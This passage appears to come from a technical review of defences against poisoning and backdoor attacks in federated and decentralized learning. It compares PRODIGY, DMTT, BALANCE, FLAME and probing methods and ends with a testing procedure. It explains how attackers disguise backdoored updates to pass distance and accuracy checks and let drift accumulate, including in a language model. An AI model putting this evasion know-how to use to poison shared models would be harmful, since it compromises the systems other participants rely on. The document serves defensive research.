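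Ergisi and colleagues tested PRODIGY on very uneven CIFAR-10 data with ten clients, three of them malicious. The third column of the table shows the best of five other defences for each attack, which a real designer could not know in advance:

| Attack | Plain averaging | Best other defence | PRODIGY |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 77% | 75% |
| Honest average, shifted slightly | 14% | 24% | 66% |
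| Honest average, reversed and shrunk | 68% | 60% | 68% |
| Honest average, reversed and enlarged | 10% | 69% | 68% |
| Flipped labels | 59% | 62% | 63% |
| Each attacker reverses its own update | 10% | 69% | 61% |

PRODIGY has its largest advantage when all attackers send the same update. It does worst when each attacker reverses its own update, because the reversed updates differ from one another. When clients also smoothed their updates over time, PRODIGY's accuracy under this reversal attack fell to 47 per cent, compared with 64 per cent for plain averaging. The researchers found that a malicious update could be closer to an honest update than another honest update was, which is the same confusion that affects C. PRODIGY works best with an accurate count of the attackers.

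### Letting each participant choose its collaborators

KeTS and PRODIGY try to identify malicious participants. DMTT and LNTrust also assess which participants are useful to a particular participant, so one hospital can ignore C while another learns from it.

In DMTT, each participant runs a neighbour's model on its own data and combines the model's accuracy and uncertainty into a score. High uncertainty suggests that the model has never seen similar data. The neighbour qualifies if its score is at least 0.6 times the participant's own and its model's norm is at most five times that of the participant's model. It must also report its connections truthfully. For example, it loses trust if it leaves the participant off its list of neighbours when the two have just exchanged messages. The participant then learns from up to five qualifying neighbours.

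These limits are generous. If the score depended on accuracy alone, a receiver with 90 per cent accuracy would accept any model above 54 per cent. C would qualify, but if E, the disguised poison, and F, the scaled copy, reported their connections truthfully, they would too, and only D would fail.

Vaishnav and colleagues simulated 100 moving participants on two sets of motion-sensor data. DMTT gave attackers no weight, but the attack was crude, adding heavy random noise to the attackers' models. On the smartphone data, DMTT reached 96.0 per cent accuracy with 10 per cent attackers and 93.6 per cent with 30 per cent, compared with about 92 per cent for participants who trained alone. With 40 to 60 per cent attackers, DMTT scored between 88 and 91 per cent, while training alone still gave about 92. This contradicts the paper's claim that DMTT always does at least as well as training alone.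 On the second dataset, the paper reports that DMTT did better than training alone at every level of attackers.

BALANCE did very badly in the same tests, with 15 per cent accuracy on the smartphone data when 60 per cent of participants were attackers. The researchers attribute this to its distance cut-off, but that explanation is hard to reconcile with the attack. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 10 to each of the model's roughly 178,000 parameters would put a poisoned model about 4,200 away, far beyond any sensible cut-off. Participants using BALANCE should have rejected those models and continued training alone, so the poor result may reflect how the researchers implemented it.

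In LNTrust, participants exchange predictions instead of parameters. Each participant sends its neighbours validation examples with the labels removed, and measures how often each neighbour predicts each class correctly. A small neural network computes weights for the neighbours' predictions from these accuracies and other evidence, such as how similar each neighbour's mix of classes is to the participant's own. The participant uses the weighted predictions both in training and when classifying new examples.

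On CIFAR-10, with 50 participants and about four neighbours each, LNTrust reached 86.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 79.1 per cent for training alone and 79.5 per cent for the best comparable method. Accuracy was 82.9 per cent when participants used only their own models after training, so about half the gain came from consulting neighbours on each new example. To consult its neighbours, a hospital would have to send them patient data, which may rule the method out.

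LNTrust doesn't help a participant whose neighbours have none of its classes. Lanier and colleagues also leave attackers to future work, so their results show that participants can use learned weights to benefit from unusual neighbours, but not that using these weights is safe. A neighbour's backdoored model could classify ordinary validation examples correctly and receive a high weight.

### The price of leniency

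A distance cut-off wide enough to admit C also lets attackers move the receiver's model further. With a = 0.5, raising the cut-off from 1.5 to 2 increases the most that accepted models can move it in one round from 0.75 to 1.0.

Accuracy cut-offs have the same problem. C scores 6 points below the receiver, so the cut-off would have to be at least 7 points to accept C in most rounds. With 200 validation examples, a poisoned model that is truly 3 points worse would then pass about 99 per cent of the time, up from 28 per cent with a 2-point cut-off.

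Malkani's results on breast cancer survival show a similar trade-off between complete rules. The measure is the percentage of comparable patient pairs that the model ranks in the right order. The last column gives the damage when the largest of the six regions attacked, not counting the loss of its honest data:

| Combining rule | Score without attackers | Points lost to the attack |
|---|---|---|
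| Krum | 69.0 | 0.8 |
| Median | 79.2 | 3.6 |
| Geometric median | 79.7 | 6.9 |
| Trimmed mean | 80.5 | 4.7 |
| Multi-Krum | 81.2 | 5.2 |
| Clipping | 81.9 | 8.7 |
| Plain averaging | 82.0 | 18.8 |

In general, the rules that reduced the model's performance least when there were no attackers allowed the largest drops under attack. The test data include only 32 deaths, so small differences between rules mean little.

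The trade-off doesn't always arise, however. On the skin lesion images, clipping scored 49.4 without attackers and lost 2.9 points when the largest centre attacked, while the median scored 44.3 and lost 3.8. Clipping did better on both measures, probably because it kept part of every centre's contribution while limiting how far any one centre could move the model. A designer should therefore compare several rules on the participants' own data before accepting more poisoning in order to include C.

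## Testing the checks against disguised poisoning

An attacker that knows the checks can shape its updates to pass them. The harm those updates can do depends on what the checks don't measure.

### What each check misses

Suppose again that the receiver's model is a linear classifier with parameters (3, 4, 0) that picks a class by the sign of its score. The third feature is 0 in all ordinary data, and the attacker's trigger sets it to 4. The input (−1, −0.5, 0) scores −5. If poisoning raises the third parameter from 0 to 1.5, this input still scores −5, but its triggered version, (−1, −0.5, 4), scores +1 and changes class.

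The poisoned model lies 1.5 from the receiver's, so a distance check with a cut-off of 1.5 accepts it. The check limits the size of a change but gives no evidence of its purpose, since an honest neighbour could differ by the same amount because it has learned something useful. In large models, the harmful part may also be a small share of the model. *Beyond Passive Aggregation* (Pan and Tang, 2026) studies hidden backdoors in decentralized learning. In the language model it tested, the middle layers hold over 80 per cent of the parameters and largely determine any distance measured over the whole model.

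The accuracy check passes the poisoned model too, because the validation data contain no triggered inputs. Testing more ordinary examples doesn't help, since the backdoor leaves accuracy and loss on them unchanged. In Pan and Tang's text experiments with plain averaging, raising the malicious share from 10 to 30 per cent increased backdoor success from 39 to 59 per cent, while accuracy stayed at about 71 per cent. Fang and colleagues found a more extreme case with FLTrust on clothing images. Test error was 19 per cent with or without a backdoor attack, but the attack succeeded on 99 per cent of targeted examples at the worst-hit participant.

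A risk score misses the same attacks as the checks it is based on. An attacker whose poisoned updates pass every check builds up a good record while it attacks. An attacker that behaves well until a chosen round also benefits, because its score takes time to fall.

### How far accepted updates can move a model

The combining formula gives the receiver's movement in one round:

w_new − w = (1 − a) × average of (wⱼ − w) over the accepted neighbours

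Here w is the receiver's model after local training. The distance check keeps each difference, wⱼ − w, no longer than the cut-off r. If a share s of the accepted updates is malicious, those updates can together move the model by at most

(1 − a) × s × r

If a = 0.5, one of the five accepted updates is malicious, and the cut-off is 1.5, the limit is 0.5 × 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.15 per round. A push of 0.15 on the third parameter raises the triggered input's score only from −5 to −4.4, so one round isn't enough to change its class. Under BALANCE's shrinking radius, the limit would fall to 0.055 by the last round if the norm of the receiver's model stayed at 5.

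Rejecting honest neighbours gives the attacker more influence, because s is a share of the accepted updates, not of all neighbours. If false alarms remove three of the four honest updates, s rises from a fifth to a half and the limit rises from 0.15 to 0.375.

The limit applies to movement from the receiver's own model. The resulting model can differ by twice as much, or 0.30, from the one the receiver would have had without the attacker, because the honest updates may lie on the opposite side of the receiver's model.

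### When small pushes add up

Suppose an attacker pushes one receiver in the same direction every round, while its honest neighbours stay where they are. If the receiver has already moved a distance e, the attacker can place its next update a further r ahead. The receiver's new distance from its honest neighbours is

new e = a × e + (1 − a) × s × (e + r)

With the same numbers, this is 0.6 × e + 0.15, which settles at 0.375. The triggered input then scores −3.5 and keeps its class. In general, the distance settles at r × s/(1 − s), so the weight a affects only how fast the receiver gets there. If half the accepted updates are malicious, the distance settles at the cut-off. If more than half are malicious, the receiver drifts so far that it starts to reject its honest neighbours' updates, which can then no longer pull it back.

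Pushes also add up if attackers move every honest participant's model in the same direction. The honest models then drift together by 0.15 per round. After ten rounds, the third parameter reaches 1.5 and the triggered input changes class. The distance check misses this because its reference, each receiver's own model, has drifted too.

Only training can then correct the drift. If training removes a share λ of the drift each round, the drift settles at 0.15/λ, which is 0.5 at λ = 0.3 and 15 at λ = 0.01. General damage makes a model wrong on ordinary examples, so honest training reduces it, but honest training may not correct a backdoor. In the example, the third feature is 0 in all honest training data, so training on prediction errors never changes the third parameter, which means λ is 0 and the drift has no limit.

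Pan and Tang used a similar equation for a whole network. In each round, a participant's contamination is 1 − λ times the weighted average of the contamination around it, plus any new poison it adds. They set λ at 0.3 for honest participants and 0 for malicious ones. They ranked participants by predicted contamination and compared this with the measured backdoor success under plain averaging. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.49 for text and 0.68 for images of traffic signs. The equation therefore roughly predicts which participants are most exposed, but the rankings do not confirm that 0.3 is the right value of λ for honest participants.

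They also derive an upper bound on contamination, but the proof wrongly applies the honest participants' fading rate to attackers. For example, a network might have one honest participant, which weights both models equally, and one attacker, which adds one unit of poison per round and gives its own model 90 per cent of the weight. According to the equation, the honest participant's contamination settles at 11.7, about five times the upper bound of 2.3.

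### Does disguise make an attack harmless?

Fang and colleagues argue that attacks lose their effect as attackers adapt to evade BALANCE. Their results support this for general damage. Even the attack designed around BALANCE's rule raised error only slightly, and they report that BALANCE withstood it on the digit data when 80 per cent of participants were malicious.

However, the need for disguise limits general damage only if the cut-off is tight. The SketchGuard experiments used a much wider radius, and attackers who stayed inside it did severe damage.

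The evidence that the checks stop disguised backdoors is much weaker. Fang and colleagues' adaptive attack aimed to raise overall error, and their backdoor attack was standard. The backdoor's low success rate against BALANCE therefore doesn't show how BALANCE would perform against a backdoor designed to pass its distance check. A backdoor needs to change the model's behaviour only on triggered inputs, so the attacker gives up less by keeping the model otherwise normal than an attacker who wants to raise overall error.

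### Backdoor attackers who know the rule

*Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of attacker in server-based federated learning, using a simulation of 20 clients training an image classifier on CIFAR-10 photographs. The attackers knew the defence and its settings and saw every honest update before sending their own, so they could try out versions of an update on a copy of the defence and keep the most harmful one that passed.

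One to four malicious clients were enough to break each of the seven defences tested. The researchers treat a backdoor success rate of 50 per cent as the threshold for failure. They also describe, but did not run, attacks on six other defences.

They attribute the failures to the size of the malicious change. Filters and clipping work well against large changes, but any filter that accepts updates will also accept a malicious change that is small enough. The opposite approach is to accept the updates and then fine-tune the combined model, which means training it further on clean data. This can overwrite a weak backdoor, but removing a strong one would also damage the model's ordinary abilities.

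Fenaux and colleagues therefore combined the two. The server filtered or limited the updates and then fine-tuned the result on 2,000 clean examples, fewer than the average client held. They added fine-tuning to several existing rules. FLAME groups updates by direction, shortens long ones and adds noise. Multi-Metrics keeps the 30 per cent of updates that score best on three distance measures. Median of means averages random groups of updates and takes the median of the averages. In the table, backdoor success is the rate with the number of attackers that broke the combined defence, or with eight if none did:

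| Rule | Attackers needed to break it alone | Attackers needed with fine-tuning | Backdoor success with fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 2 | More than 8 | 14% |
| Krum | 1 | More than 8 | 27% |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | More than 8 | 36% |
| Norm clipping | 1 | 4 | 68% |
| Median of means | 2 | 2 | 85% |

The paper calls the first three combinations "undefeated" because the backdoor succeeded less than half the time against them. But a backdoor that works on 14 to 36 per cent of triggered inputs could still be very useful to an attacker. Most existing attacks, which were not designed around the defence, succeeded only 3 to 4 per cent of the time against the same combinations. Testing only those attacks would have made the defences look several times safer.

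When the researchers gave clients uneven data, the backdoor success rates were 13, 20 and 38 per cent, close to the original results. Fine-tuning sometimes reduced accuracy on ordinary images. With eight attackers, it lowered FLAME's accuracy from 80 to 75 per cent.

The attacks may also have been weaker than the paper suggests. Fenaux and colleagues reused the attacks designed against each filter, arguing that the best attack on the filter is also the best attack on the filter and fine-tuning combined. This assumes that only the size of a malicious change determines whether it survives fine-tuning. Two changes of the same size could differ in how well they survive, so a full test would need an attack designed against the filter and fine-tuning together.

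It is also unclear how well the method would work in decentralized learning. Fine-tuning requires clean examples that represent the overall data, and a single hospital's records may cover only some of the cases the model has to handle.

### Checking the training data

Another approach is to check the data before training. Nijsse, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Attested Federated Learning*, tested this on a shared intrusion detector for water systems. A program learned physical relations from clean recordings. For example, a running pump should produce its normal flow, and a tank's level should change with the water entering and leaving it. The system rejects a client if more than 1 per cent of its training rows break any of these relations.

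The main experiment used a server and ten clients, three of them malicious. The malicious clients trained on attack recordings that were labelled as normal operation, so that the shared detector would learn to ignore those attacks. Under plain averaging, this did not lower the detector's overall F1 score, which was 0.771 without the malicious clients and 0.773 with them. But the share of targeted attack data that the detector caught fell from 19.8 to 13.3 per cent.

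With nine physical relations, the check rejected all 60 batches of fabricated data and 57 of 60 batches containing recorded attacks. The attackers then adjusted the recorded readings to satisfy the relations. This raised the number of accepted batches from three to 38 of the 60 (63 per cent).

The adjustment that disguised the poison also weakened it. Across five combining rules, it removed 55 per cent of the damage to detection of the targeted attacks, even when no batches were rejected. Rejecting the batches that still failed the checks raised this to 78 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 57 to 97).

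The result may be optimistic because of how the researchers chose the relations. They began with five, then relaxed the selection rules after those five missed a ten-hour attack in the evaluation dataset. With the original five, the check accepted 51 of the 60 adjusted batches and gave no significant protection beyond the effect of the adjustment.

The check rejected none of the 25 honest clients' datasets across three water systems, which is encouraging but limited evidence that false alarms are rare. Even if the datasets were independent, this result would be compatible with a true false alarm rate of up to about 11 per cent. They are not fully independent, because the clients in each experiment held different periods from the same system's records. Data from plants with different equipment could break each other's relations much more often.

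A data check also misses clients that train on honest data and then alter their updates. Two ways of doing this lowered detection of the targeted attacks by 7.1 and 8.8 percentage points under plain averaging. Nijsse and colleagues therefore recommend checking both data and updates. They also built a cryptographic proof that lets a client show that its data satisfy the relations without revealing the data. But the proof doesn't show that the client trained on those data, so an attacker could use clean data for the check and train on something else.

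### Probing models for hidden backdoors

Pan and Tang's defence tries to reveal a backdoor without knowing its trigger. A defender runs three tests on a neighbour's model:

- It feeds the model meaningless inputs, such as random words or visual noise. An honest model should be unsure how to classify them, while a backdoored one may be unusually confident.
- It adds small random changes to the model's internal representation of an input and measures how much the predictions change.
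- It runs a few clean examples and looks for a small number of internal units with unusually strong responses.

The defender compares each result with the median for the neighbours it has tested and updates a trust score. Only a fifth of the participants are defenders. The method places them at well-connected points, or where they can cover as many other participants as possible. The remaining participants give 50 per cent of the weight to their own model, 45 per cent to neighbouring defenders and 5 per cent to other neighbours.

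The experiments used decentralized networks of 20 participants. The table gives average accuracy and backdoor success in a scale-free network, which has a few highly connected hubs, with 30 per cent of participants malicious:

| Defence | Text: accuracy | Text: backdoor success | Traffic signs: accuracy | Traffic signs: backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 71% | 59% | 79% | 60% |
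| Krum | 71% | 40% | 76% | 67% |
| Trimmed mean | 72% | 46% | 78% | 27% |
| FLAME | 62% | 12% | 74% | 10% |
| Probing, defenders placed at random | 69% | 29% | 84% | 13% |
| Probing, defenders placed by the method | 71% | 10% | 85% | 4% |

Probing reduced backdoor success about as much as FLAME did on text and somewhat more on traffic signs, and accuracy was much better with probing on both. But each figure averages only three runs, and the 10 per cent result for text has a standard error of about 4 points. In a network where every participant had the same number of neighbours, backdoor success on text was 19 per cent with probing and 7 per cent with FLAME.

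Placing defenders carefully usually worked better than placing them at random, but not always. In the equal-neighbour network with 20 per cent malicious participants, the backdoor success rate on traffic signs was 8 per cent with carefully placed defenders and 5 per cent with randomly placed ones.

The attacks in these experiments were designed to evade distance and direction checks, so the results don't show how probing would perform against an attacker that had prepared for it. Pan and Tang argue that attackers cannot prepare because the probes are private and partly random, but two of the three meaningless image inputs were fixed patterns described in the paper. An attacker could also train its model to behave normally on many random inputs. The researchers expect the second test to catch this, but they did not try it.

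The trust formula could also cause many false alarms. It measures each neighbour's distance from the median in units of the median deviation, so on every test at least half the neighbours are one unit or more away. A neighbour exactly one unit away on all three tests gets a rating of e⁻³, or about 0.05. If it keeps getting that rating, its trust will fall from the initial 0.5 to below the acceptance cut-off of 0.4, even if it is honest. Pan and Tang do not report how many honest neighbours their defenders rejected. They acknowledge that extremely uneven data can make honest and malicious updates impossible to tell apart.

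The design also departs from zero trust because ordinary participants rely heavily on defenders. An attacker that compromised a participant's only neighbouring defender would control 45 per cent of the weight in that participant's next model.

### A test procedure

No one of these studies covers everything a designer needs to know:

| Study | Setting | What the attackers prepared for | Malicious share | Uneven data | False alarms reported |
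|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Decentralized | BALANCE's rule, but only for general damage | Up to 80% | Yes | No |
| Fenaux and colleagues | Server | The filter, but not the filter and fine-tuning together | 5 to 40% | Yes | No |
| Nijsse and colleagues | Server | The physical relations | 30 or 40% | Clients drawn from one system's records | Yes |
| Pan and Tang | Decentralized | Distance and direction checks, but not the probes | 10 to 30% | Not stated | No |

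A designer can fill these gaps by testing the complete defence in the following order, on the network and data it will protect.

1. **Fix the settings first.** Choose the cut-offs on clean data and keep them unchanged during the attack tests. If a result leads to a change, test the new version on fresh data.

2. **Measure the defence without attackers.** Record each honest participant's accuracy and the share of its updates that others reject. Also add the trigger to test inputs from other classes and count how many already receive the target label, since some will do so by mistake. For comparison, run the system with the malicious participants left out, as Nijsse and colleagues did, so that the loss of their honest data does not count as poisoning damage.

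3. **Give the attacker full knowledge.** It should know every check, weight and cut-off, and be able to try updates on a copy of the defence. If the defence uses random probes, the attacker should know how the defender generates them but not the values drawn in each round. Test general damage and backdoors separately, and design each attack against all the checks together.

4. **Vary the malicious share.** Start with one attacker and continue to at least half the participants. Two attackers out of 20 did not break Multi-Metrics, but four did. Record the share among each participant's neighbours and among the updates it accepts, and include the most harmful positions in the network as well as random ones.

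5. **Repeat the tests with uneven data.** Include at least one honest participant with cases that nobody else has. This shows whether the defence protects the network by excluding the participants it most needs to learn from.

6. **Vary the timing.** Let attackers start in the first round, after they have earned high trust, and in the last few rounds. Also let some attack intermittently. General damage was worse from early attacks than from late ones in Fang and colleagues' test of the median rule, but backdoors may show the opposite pattern. If honest training removes 30 per cent of a backdoor each round, only 3 per cent remains after ten clean rounds, while a backdoor added in the last round has no time to fade.

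7. **Repeat each test enough times.** If backdoor success varies between runs with a standard deviation of 8 points, the average of three runs has a standard error of 4.6 points, and the average of 20 runs has one of 1.8. The number of triggered test inputs matters too, since no successes in 100 inputs is still compatible with a true rate of 3 per cent.

For every test, the designer should report ordinary accuracy, backdoor success and the false alarm rate, both averaged across honest participants and for the worst-off one. Without the false alarm rate, a defence that rejects every update could look perfect because no backdoor would succeed, even though participants would learn nothing from each other.
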